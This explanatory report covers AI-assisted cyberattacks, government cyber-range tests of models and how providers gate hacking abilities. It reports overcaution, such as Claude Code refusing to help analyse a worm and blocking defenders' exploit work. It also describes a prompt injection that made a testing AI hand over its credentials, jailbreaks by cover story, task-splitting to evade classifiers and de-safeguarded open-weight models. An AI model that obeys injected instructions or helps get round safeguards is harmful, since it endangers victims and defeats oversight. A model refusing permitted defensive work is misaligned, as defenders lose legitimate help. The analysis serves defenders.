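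The activist got into 14 of 42 targets, a higher success rate than GTG-1002's, but a small party's website is a much easier target than a large technology company. Anthropic presents the case as evidence that AI can turn low-level activists into serious threats. That is plausible, but Anthropic does not establish what this person could have done without Claude. The activist had built a custom scanner to find exposed keys, which suggests some programming ability unless AI wrote the scanner too.

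The students in GTG-10007 also had some experience. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group's lead agent divided work among many sub-agents and saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions. Thirteen more agents ran on a schedule and collected public material, some of it from US military websites. People stepped in mainly when the agents found a way into a network. The group targeted about 50 organisations, but Anthropic describes only three where the group obtained data or internal access: an education company, a retailer and a Southeast Asian government agency.

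GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, came closest to removing people from the attack itself. The criminal's agents tested websites for flaws and exploited them without supervision. In one earlier intrusion, the criminal had taken about 26 gigabytes of data and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The criminal next targeted AI companies. At one of them, the criminal used prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that an automated testing system would read. The AI in that system followed the instructions and gave the criminal its credentials, including keys for several AI providers. The criminal then tried similar attacks on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never gained access to it.

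Several of these attackers had automated some of the checking that GTG-1002's operators did by hand. GTG-50020's framework retested each claimed means of access before adding it to a report. GTG-10007 instructed its agents to supply evidence for suspected flaws and tried the exploits on copies of the product. Such tests can catch a password that doesn't work, because the login fails. They are less useful for judging whether a stolen document has intelligence value, and people still reviewed the stolen material and decided how to profit from it.

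Several of the most serious breaches that Anthropic found came from operations in which a person directed every step, so more automation did not always mean more damage. Automation mostly let attackers work faster and on more targets at once, which can make small victims worth attacking.

Anthropic concluded from its study of 832 banned accounts that skill at organising agents now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. Organising agents can still take technical skill. GTG-1002 needed capable programmers to build its framework, although attackers without such programmers can now download a framework instead.

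### Attacks seen by Microsoft, Google and others

Microsoft and Google also sell AI models, but they investigate attacks on their customers' systems, so their evidence doesn't depend on a model's logs. In March 2026, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) described only early experiments with agents. Attackers were not yet using them at scale, and poor reliability and the risk to the attackers limited their use. Microsoft's annual security report dates the first documented automated ransomware extortion attack to early July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026).

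In the same month, a developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free Chinese-language framework for penetration tests, the break-ins that companies commission to find their own weaknesses. The developer withdrew the code in October, but other people had already copied it. Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026) reports that by November, Microsoft had linked ARTEX to six threat groups, including the Chinese group Salt Typhoon and the North Korean group Onyx Sleet.

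A person using ARTEX sets the scope of the attack. A planner agent reads a record of everything found so far and issues a short instruction. Worker agents carry it out with standard hacking tools and add what they learn to the record, and the planner chooses the next step. This continues until the agents reach the goal or a set limit. ARTEX works with almost any model, including open-weight models altered to stop them refusing requests. When one account reaches its usage limit, ARTEX can switch to another key or provider, according to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖”*. A single AI provider therefore cannot see all of an attack or stop it by closing an account.

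The largest reported ARTEX campaign involved ConnectWise, an American company whose software IT firms use to manage their clients' systems. Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, stole the credentials of several ConnectWise cloud applications by an unknown method. Customers had given these applications access to their Microsoft 365 accounts, so the group could sign in as the applications without anyone's password. It tried this against more than 2,250 organisations in October 2026. In some attacks it gained privileged access within three hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the allegations.

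The group also used automated password guessing against 327 accounts at eight organisations, and all of its more than 151,000 attempts failed. The guessing peaked at 2,900 attempts a minute. Singh (2026), in *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally*, wrongly gives this figure as the rate of sign-ins to the 2,250 organisations. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* reports the guessing and the sign-ins separately. Singh does include Microsoft's warning that a successful sign-in does not prove that anyone took data.

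The security company Huntress also found sign-in activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000 organisations, with more than 300 successful. The sign-ins went through the organisations in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which Huntress thought indicated a script working through a list. These findings are good independent evidence of the break-ins, but the stolen credentials and a simple script could explain much of their scale. ARTEX may have helped more with the work inside each organisation, such as finding accounts with greater privileges.

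Amazon obtained more direct evidence of agents at work from the decoy systems it runs to attract attackers. Some of the decoys imitate the APIs of popular AI models. Between 3 October and 5 November, agents running ARTEX sent these decoys requests that contained records of the agents' own campaigns, according to *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*. Amazon could therefore read material that normally only a model's provider sees. In the most significant campaign, the agents stole keys for AI services and used those services to search for more keys.

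Microsoft also investigated a break-in at an unnamed internet provider, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data in Minutes*. Seven minutes after the first activity Microsoft detected, the attackers were querying subscribers' names, addresses and telephone numbers. When the network blocked their outgoing connections, they found another route within minutes. Microsoft thought this speed strongly suggested AI, though a skilled person with prepared tools might be as fast. The better evidence is that the attackers communicated with a web domain hosting a control panel for CyberStrikeAI, another agent framework. Microsoft concluded that the framework had assisted parts of the attack but that the evidence did not show the attack was fully autonomous. It saw similar patterns in seven other intrusions but has not confirmed that they involved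 CyberStrikeAI.

Google says that exploit_agent, the framework that turned software updates into exploits, automated the whole sequence from finding a flaw to breaking in. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*) that it was the first such case her team had found. Unlike GTG-1002's framework, it did not wait for a person to approve each exploit. Google found it on a server that its operator had left exposed, together with Russian-language comments and data stolen from victims. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not say how many victims there were or show that the framework's exploits had been used to steal the data. The server is therefore good evidence that someone built an attack system that needed no approval, but weaker evidence of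 how well it worked.

An August 2026 campaign against users of PaperCut, a print-management program, began four days after the disclosure of two flaws and hit hundreds of organisations, according to the monitoring company GreyNoise. AI's role in this attack is less certain. Google thinks the attacker probably used it to build and test the exploits and to compile a list of targets, as reported in TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*.

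Agents also generate a lot of conspicuous traffic. ARTEX sends bursts of varied requests, retries failed techniques at machine speed, and by default does not disguise this activity. Defenders can detect the pattern even when attackers keep changing their IP addresses. Google's analysts wrote that the frameworks currently "trade stealth for velocity", but expect attackers to become stealthier.

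## How much AI adds to what attackers can do

Uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and what the same attacker would have achieved without it. Anthropic assesses it by speed (how long an attack takes), scale (how many victims an attacker can handle) and depth. Depth is loosely defined as how far the attacker gets into a victim's systems and how much they can do there.

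Case reports almost never show what would have happened without AI. A provider's logs record the attack that happened, and nobody can rerun it without the model. Investigators have to estimate the difference, as Jacob Klein did when he said that GTG-1002's campaign would have needed about ten people. Such an estimate depends on whether they assume that, without Claude, the attacker would have turned to another model, used ordinary hacking tools, hired someone or given up.

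Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated attackers may use open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. If so, beginners are overrepresented in Anthropic's records, which could make AI look more useful to beginners than to experts.

### Speed, scale and depth in one campaign

The case of GTG-50029, the French-speaking activist who worked alone, shows how hard the three measures are to apply, though scale is the easiest. The activist got into at least 14 organisations, copied an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases and built a search engine holding tens of millions of rows. Few people could do all of that by hand in a single campaign, although ordinary scripts could have done part of the copying and sorting.

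The activist also went deep into some of these systems. On one website, the activist hid a backdoor among the font files and altered the backups so that restoring the site would infect it again. On a media outlet's site, the activist added a script that profiled thousands of readers' browsers, and used it to hunt for the editors' login sessions. These tricks aren't new, but a beginner might not think of them. Claude added depth to the attack if it suggested altering the backups, but mainly saved some work if the activist asked for that.

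The activist developed and debugged the WordPress exploit with Claude in one session, including a test environment. Anthropic gives no earlier exploit by the same person for comparison, so it is unclear how much time, if any, Claude saved.

### Tests on short tasks

Controlled tests avoid some of these problems because every model attempts the same task under the same conditions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published the longest series of these tests on hacking. In its simpler tests, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. Models' success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). No model could complete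 an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

AISI also assigns each task the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's success rates to calculate a time horizon, the length of task that the model would complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

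In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months, which means almost a threefold increase per year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold per year. The newer estimate doesn't depend much on any one model, since leaving one out gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the software-engineering tests of METR, a research non-profit, so the fast growth probably isn't specific to AISI's own tasks.

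Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* left open whether a faster trend had begun, because the tasks had become too easy to settle the question. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over the years. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

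### Simulated networks

A real intrusion requires many such steps in the right order, across several machines. AISI tests whether AI models can do this on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. In both, the model starts with access to the network.

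| Range | Model | Result published | Attempts that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
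| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It finished in three of its ten attempts, and a newer version finished in six of ten. With so few attempts, the difference could be partly luck, but the newer version was probably more capable because it also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. AISI gave each attempt up to 100 million tokens and expected better results with more.

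These two ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company's network. AISI notes that they have no active defenders or defensive software, and that a model isn't penalised for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access, but couldn't say how the model would do against good defences.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence agency. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research systems, and runs automated endpoint protection, which looks for malicious activity on individual machines. The designers planted no attack route, unlike in the earlier ranges, where they had built in a chain of weaknesses for the model to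 find. They asked the models to obtain the stored form of an administrator's password in the research network, and gave them no hints.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how OpenAI's two Astra models solved the range. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report, adds that AISI had been raising its forecasts all year and regards the result as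 support for OpenAI's decision to rate both models as a critical cyber risk.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was also off because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. An error in the router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. The models still had no passwords, but they started closer to the goal than AISI had intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* calls this starting point "a position of assumed compromise" and says the researchers plan to correct it in the next version.

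The most important omission is probably a security team. Software ran on the machines, but no person or AI was investigating alerts or shutting the intruder out. The median run took 15 hours, which would give an attentive team a lot of time to notice something but would help a company much less if nobody checked its alerts overnight.

Real networks can also be easier to attack than the Zero Energy range, which has no staff to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in most companies. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says the range may be more secure than many live networks. He thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, but he does not take the result as proof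 that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

These results are for models working alone, and AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. A model that can finish a 20-hour attack might save an expert about half a working week, but it would provide the entire attack to someone who could never have finished it. Measuring how much a model helps would require comparing how people perform on the same range with and without it.

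### What investigators see in real attacks

Google reported more serious threats over the same months, although attackers were often using older models than the ones AISI tested. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had not seen state-backed hackers or propagandists achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". AI was helping them get more done in research, phishing and programming. Google had found a tool advertised as having autonomous agents, but no evidence that anyone was using them in real operations.

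That judgement covered only what Google had seen. Anthropic had disclosed GTG-1002's agent-run campaign three months earlier, so the two companies' evidence already supported somewhat different conclusions.

By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers' use of AI as "industrial-scale". For the first time, it reported a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. It also reported that a suspected Chinese group had deployed AI agents against a Japanese technology firm. One of the group's programs kept a lasting record of the target's systems, which the agent used to choose its next tool. Google still saw no breakthrough in propaganda campaigns. In November it reported exploit_agent, which needed no human approval.

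Google's later findings therefore made its February judgement on automation out of date. They are weaker evidence that the attacks themselves are of a new kind. The criminals' zero-day exploit, for example, still needed a valid password.

The available national incident statistics don't separate attacks that used AI, so they can't show whether these cases are typical. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Of these, 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways: phishing, misuse of valid accounts, attacks on public-facing applications, or attacks on remote-access services.

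The 88% figure is weaker evidence against AI's importance than it looks. A phishing message counts as phishing whether a person or a model wrote it, and an exploit counts as an attack on a public-facing application even if an agent developed it overnight. Incident responders usually have to infer AI use, so even a careful count would miss much of it.

Evidence on speed has a similar gap. Anthropic describes breaches that took two or three hours, but it selected those cases because they were notable. To show that AI has made attacks faster in general, investigators would have to compare typical times before and after attackers adopted it, and account for other changes such as attackers getting better stolen credentials.

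### Cheaper attacks or more capable attackers

One view is that AI mainly makes known methods easier to use, and Anthropic's data support it well. None of the operations in its September 2026 report depended on a wholly new technique, and attackers mostly relied on stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched equipment. All 13,873 observations of malicious activity in its study of banned accounts fitted ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, takes this view in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. He says an "unprecedented rise" in incidents is possible because attackers can now find and exploit old weaknesses on a huge scale.

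AI can do a lot of harm just by making attacks cheaper. An attack is worthwhile for a criminal if the chance of success multiplied by the likely gain is greater than the cost. Suppose a small firm would pay a $20,000 ransom and an attack has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding. The expected gain is $2,000, so a criminal who would have to spend $5,000 on skilled labour will leave the firm alone. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the firm becomes a worthwhile target, even though its defences and the method of attack haven't changed.

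The other view is that AI lets unskilled people do what used to require a team. Anthropic holds this view as well, under the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". In August 2025 it had already reported that a criminal with only basic coding skills sold ransomware made with AI. Some ShinyHunters affiliates stole data from networks they often didn't understand. Zero Energy adds the most direct evidence, because the model needed only a goal and a way into the network. A person who can supply both would probably need little other hacking skill.

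The ATT&CK result is compatible with this second view. The catalogue lists techniques, such as ways to steal a password, and a beginner who directs an agent uses the same ones as an expert. Anthropic notes that the catalogue has no entry yet for an AI that runs a whole attack and decides what to do next.

But few of the attackers in the best-documented cases were complete beginners. The Changsha students had relevant training, and GTG-1002 had capable programmers. Someone who wanted to repeat the Zero Energy result would also have to get past the safeguards on the public Astra models, or wait for a comparable open-weight model, which the NCSC expects during 2027. Cheaper labour seems the better explanation for the attacks documented so far. The tests suggest that this could change quickly, because the models in most of Anthropic's cases were weaker than those that solved Zero Energy.

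An experiment could test whether AI mainly saves attackers labour or replaces skill. Researchers would randomly assign beginners and experienced hackers to attack a test network with or without an AI model, while a security team responds to alerts. If AI mainly saves labour, experts with the model would finish sooner than experts without it, and most beginners would still fail. If it replaces skill, beginners with the model would do about as well as experts without it.

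Investigators could also follow individual attackers over time. If a known criminal group starts using AI and hits five times as many small firms, that is evidence that AI makes labour cheaper. If a person with no history of hacking gets into several well-defended companies, that is evidence that AI supplies skill the attacker lacks, especially if the logs show that the model chose the methods and the person only approved them. Investigators could also look at what attackers do after a provider bans them. Those who continue by hand at a slower pace already had the skill. If an attacker stops, they may have depended on the model, but investigators would first have to rule out that they had moved to another one.

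## How model providers stop hacking with their models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train their models to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers on requests and answers, watch how accounts behave over time and ban the ones they judge malicious. When they find evidence of a break-in, they may also warn the victim.

### One request through the layers

A customer asks a hosted model to write a working exploit for a known flaw in a company's server software. The customer might be a criminal trying to break in, or the company's security engineer checking whether the server is at risk.

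Providers' first defense is to train the model to refuse hacking requests. But the model has access only to the conversation and can't check who is asking, so a good cover story sometimes works, as it did for GTG-1002 with Claude and for a Chinese group with Gemini.

In a set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement, because OpenAI generated the requests with attacker models instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. Attackers can also keep trying after a refusal. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about six times out of ten. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and OpenAI ran this test without the classifiers that customers'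 requests also have to pass.

OpenAI checks every conversation with Astra in two steps, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Fast classifiers determine whether the topic is cybersecurity, or biology and chemistry. If it is, a slower model compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors Astra's activations, the numbers the model calculates internally as it writes. When these resemble patterns that tend to precede harmful text, the system pauses the answer and checks it before blocking it or letting it continue.

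Anthropic divides what its classifiers block into prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk uses that also have legitimate purposes, such as developing exploits. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent some high-risk requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

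Lying about the purpose of a request should work less well against a classifier that also examines the answer. But classifiers can miss an unfamiliar jailbreak. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got help with exploit development, and the company says it added protections against them. Four private testing organisations found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria.

If the customer keeps asking for exploits, OpenAI can review the whole account, automatically and sometimes by hand, for patterns such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together or search for flaws on a large scale. It can then monitor the account more closely, ban it, or apply a stricter setting under which Astra refuses most of the ambiguous requests it would normally answer. It can also invite the customer to apply for vetted access, which is probably the right outcome for the company's engineer.

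Account review works badly when an account doesn't correspond to one person. Attackers can spread their requests over several accounts or use stolen API keys. A business that builds a product on the API may have thousands of users behind one account. OpenAI lets such businesses attach an identifier to each user's requests, so OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the rest.

Banning an account stops further requests from it, but the attacker can open another. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026, about 16 a week. Nobody can judge how good its detection is from this number without knowing how many malicious accounts it missed. Individual cases suggest that detection can be slow. For example, the French-speaking activist GTG-50029 ran a campaign on stolen keys for a month.

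A provider may also be able to identify victims from a banned account's logs. After detecting GTG-1002, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign. During that time it banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with authorities. Such warnings often come after the theft, but victims can still change passwords and look for backdoors.

### The dual-use problem

Requests for exploits are hard to handle because attackers and defenders need the same information, which security researchers call dual-use. A defender may have to reproduce a known flaw to confirm that a patch works, and might word the request exactly as a criminal would. The defender, unlike the criminal, has permission to test the system, but neither a model nor a classifier can confirm this from the text.

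Attackers can also divide a task into parts that each look harmless. A system administrator might ordinarily ask about a network setting, an error message or a piece of code. GTG-1002's framework divided its work this way automatically. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and says it assesses risk over a whole operation or campaign. It has also widened the context that its monitoring covers for high-risk users.

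This only helps if the provider can tell that separate requests are parts of the same attack. OpenAI may therefore limit how business customers use its more permissive models if it doesn't keep their requests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). No single provider can link the requests if the attacker sends them to different companies. A provider could refuse more of the harmless-looking requests, but it would then also refuse many more from administrators.

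### Access by tier

OpenAI and Anthropic mainly address the dual-use problem by checking the customer as well as the request. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* describes how the three access levels of May 2026 handled a request to write an exploit for a known flaw. The public model refused. The model at the middle level wrote the exploit and its documentation. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the least restricted, also ran the exploit against a test server and took control of it.

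OpenAI now calls the two vetted levels Daybreak Blue, which loosens the restrictions on its general models, and Daybreak Red, which provides models trained specially for security work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra's completion rate with Blue access rose from 2.4% to 92% for proof-of-concept exploits (programs that demonstrate a flaw) and from 7.4% to 76.9% for simulated attacks. Blue access doesn't remove every limit, since Astra still fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests.

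Anthropic began with two programmes. Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to the Mythos models, and the Cyber Verification Program loosened the restrictions on Opus and Sonnet for vetted security teams. In October 2026 Anthropic merged them into three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. It also tested Claude Opus 5.5 under different levels of access on ten multi-stage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. The results in the first three rows below come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), and those in the last row come from ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

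| Access | Permitted work | Who can apply | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Code review, patching known flaws, sorting security alerts | No application needed | All 50 attempts hit a block at the first prompt |
| Defense | Also incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | 46 hit a block, 4 succeeded |
| Red Team | Also authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Organisations only | None hit a block, 34 succeeded |
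| Specialized | Also authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | 67.6% succeeded with no safeguards, which stands for this tier |

Anthropic ran these tests itself and used complete attacks, whose purpose is easier to recognise than that of a few separate questions. An unverified attacker who split an attack into separate questions might get further than the first row suggests. At the Red Team tier, Opus 5.5 did about as well as with no safeguards. Anthropic still blocks some actions at that tier, such as deploying ransomware, but otherwise relies mostly on vetting customers beforehand and monitoring what they do.

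Vetted accounts are attractive targets for theft. Anthropic requires Defense customers to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it no longer accepts long-lived keys. It limits the Red Team tier to 75 users per organisation and the Specialized tier to 25. For high-risk tools in Daybreak Red, OpenAI accepts connections only from approved internet addresses, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. Anthropic also requires most customers in its programme to let it keep their data to check for misuse, but it exempts some organisations that already have permission to use its strongest models without data retention.

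The two companies initially disagreed about how widely to share these abilities. Gold (2026), in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, reported that OpenAI planned to give access to vetted agencies at every level of US government, while Anthropic limited access to a small consortium. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, argued that cyber defence shouldn't be reserved for the largest companies. Anthropic thought that slower, more controlled access would better restrain an arms race with hackers. Their policies have since become more alike, as Anthropic opened Mythos to more defenders and OpenAI released Astra in stages.

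Google restricts the most cyber-capable configuration of Gemini 3.8 Flash to a separate access tier, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. Like Anthropic, Google disables attackers' accounts.

### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI decides which safeguards a model needs partly through its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules on dangerous abilities. A model reaches the High cyber level if it can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. It reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

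- It can find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

On 1 September 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. The evidence included tests in which experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no technical advice. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and another 12 to adapt it to the official release. It also found several previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain full control from an ordinary user account, all within 12 hours.

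Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber abilities, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting real flaws, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's two published successes are impressive but don't by themselves show that Astra could successfully attack "many" such systems. Astra's later success on AISI's Zero Energy range makes the rating look more reasonable, though that range had no human defenders.

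OpenAI released Astra two days after the rating. The public version would review code for security flaws but block requests to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Only a small group of testers got access to Astra's full cyber abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, but that OpenAI declined to name the companies.

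OpenAI has kept this division for its later models. It treats GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper models it added on 22 September, as High, and gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors. In November it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates Critical and offers only to selected Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI had described GPT-5.5-Cyber as less restricted than the standard model but no more capable. GPT-6 Cyber is both less restricted and more capable. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that it did better than Astra on most security tasks, even those that Astra didn't refuse.

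### Security researchers who are blocked

In April 2026, researchers complained that Anthropic's Claude Code had begun to block exploit development it had helped with only days earlier, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from several companies' leading models.

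Models sometimes refuse to help with clearly defensive work. A writer for AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude Code to help analyse a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that searched victims' computers for Claude Code's files. Claude Code refused and directed the writer to the verification programme.

Verification does help some researchers. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, got approval a few days after applying. Anthropic told him that ransomware was still off limits, but he thought the remaining controls looked more like a suggestion than a firm barrier. His experience raises the worry that safeguards may become too weak once a customer passes the check.

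Anthropic and OpenAI admit that they block some legitimate work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run, and warned that they might interrupt even work that doesn't seem related to security. Anthropic points researchers to its verification programme and says it is still trying to reduce false positives. Fintable (2026) published a reply to one customer in which Anthropic's safeguards team also offered a form for reporting wrongly blocked work.

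Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Independent researchers cannot join the Red Team tier. Approved customers may still have permitted work blocked.

OpenAI's exploit tests used tasks that are useful for defence, so the public version's 2.4% completion rate gives some idea of both how much legitimate work the safeguards prevent and how hard they are to get past. Most customers never ask for an exploit, so the figure isn't a false-positive rate for ordinary use.

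### Models outside the providers' control

Account checks and provider-run classifiers don't apply to an open-weight model that an attacker runs privately. The developer can train the model to refuse hacking requests before releasing it, but anyone with the parameters can train it to stop refusing. ARTEX already works with such models. A copy made by distillation might also lack the original's safeguards.

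Baker said attackers "don’t need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm", according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). Restricting Astra therefore does little to prevent phishing or simple malware, which weaker models can already help with. It matters more for the newest abilities, such as finding zero-days in hardened software, but probably only for a while. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this period a "defender’s window". This period could end during 2027, when the NCSC expects comparable open-weight models.

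The benefit of the delay depends on how many flaws defenders fix before then. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. These figures don't measure how many flaws were fixed, and attackers can keep using a flaw until the software's maker releases a patch and users install it.

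## How a model is copied through its answers

Distillation, which rival developers use to copy hosted models, began as ordinary engineering work on making large models cheaper to run.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Averaging the predictions of several large neural networks usually beats any one of them, but running them all for every user takes too much computing power. The three Google researchers therefore trained one small network to imitate the whole group.

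In ordinary training, a network that classifies photographs learns from the correct label alone. A trained teacher also gives small probabilities to the wrong labels, and these show which things resemble each other. In the researchers' example, a network is unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still much more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. A student that learns to match all the probabilities learns these resemblances too.

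A confident teacher's smaller probabilities can be so close to zero that they hardly affect the student's training. Hinton and his colleagues therefore softened them with a number called the temperature, T. The network first calculates a score z for each option, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more equal. A teacher that gives three options probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at T = 1 gives them about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 at T = 2. The student uses the same raised temperature during training and returns to T = 1 afterwards.

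Training adjusts the student's weights to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

T² · KL(p‖q), where KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

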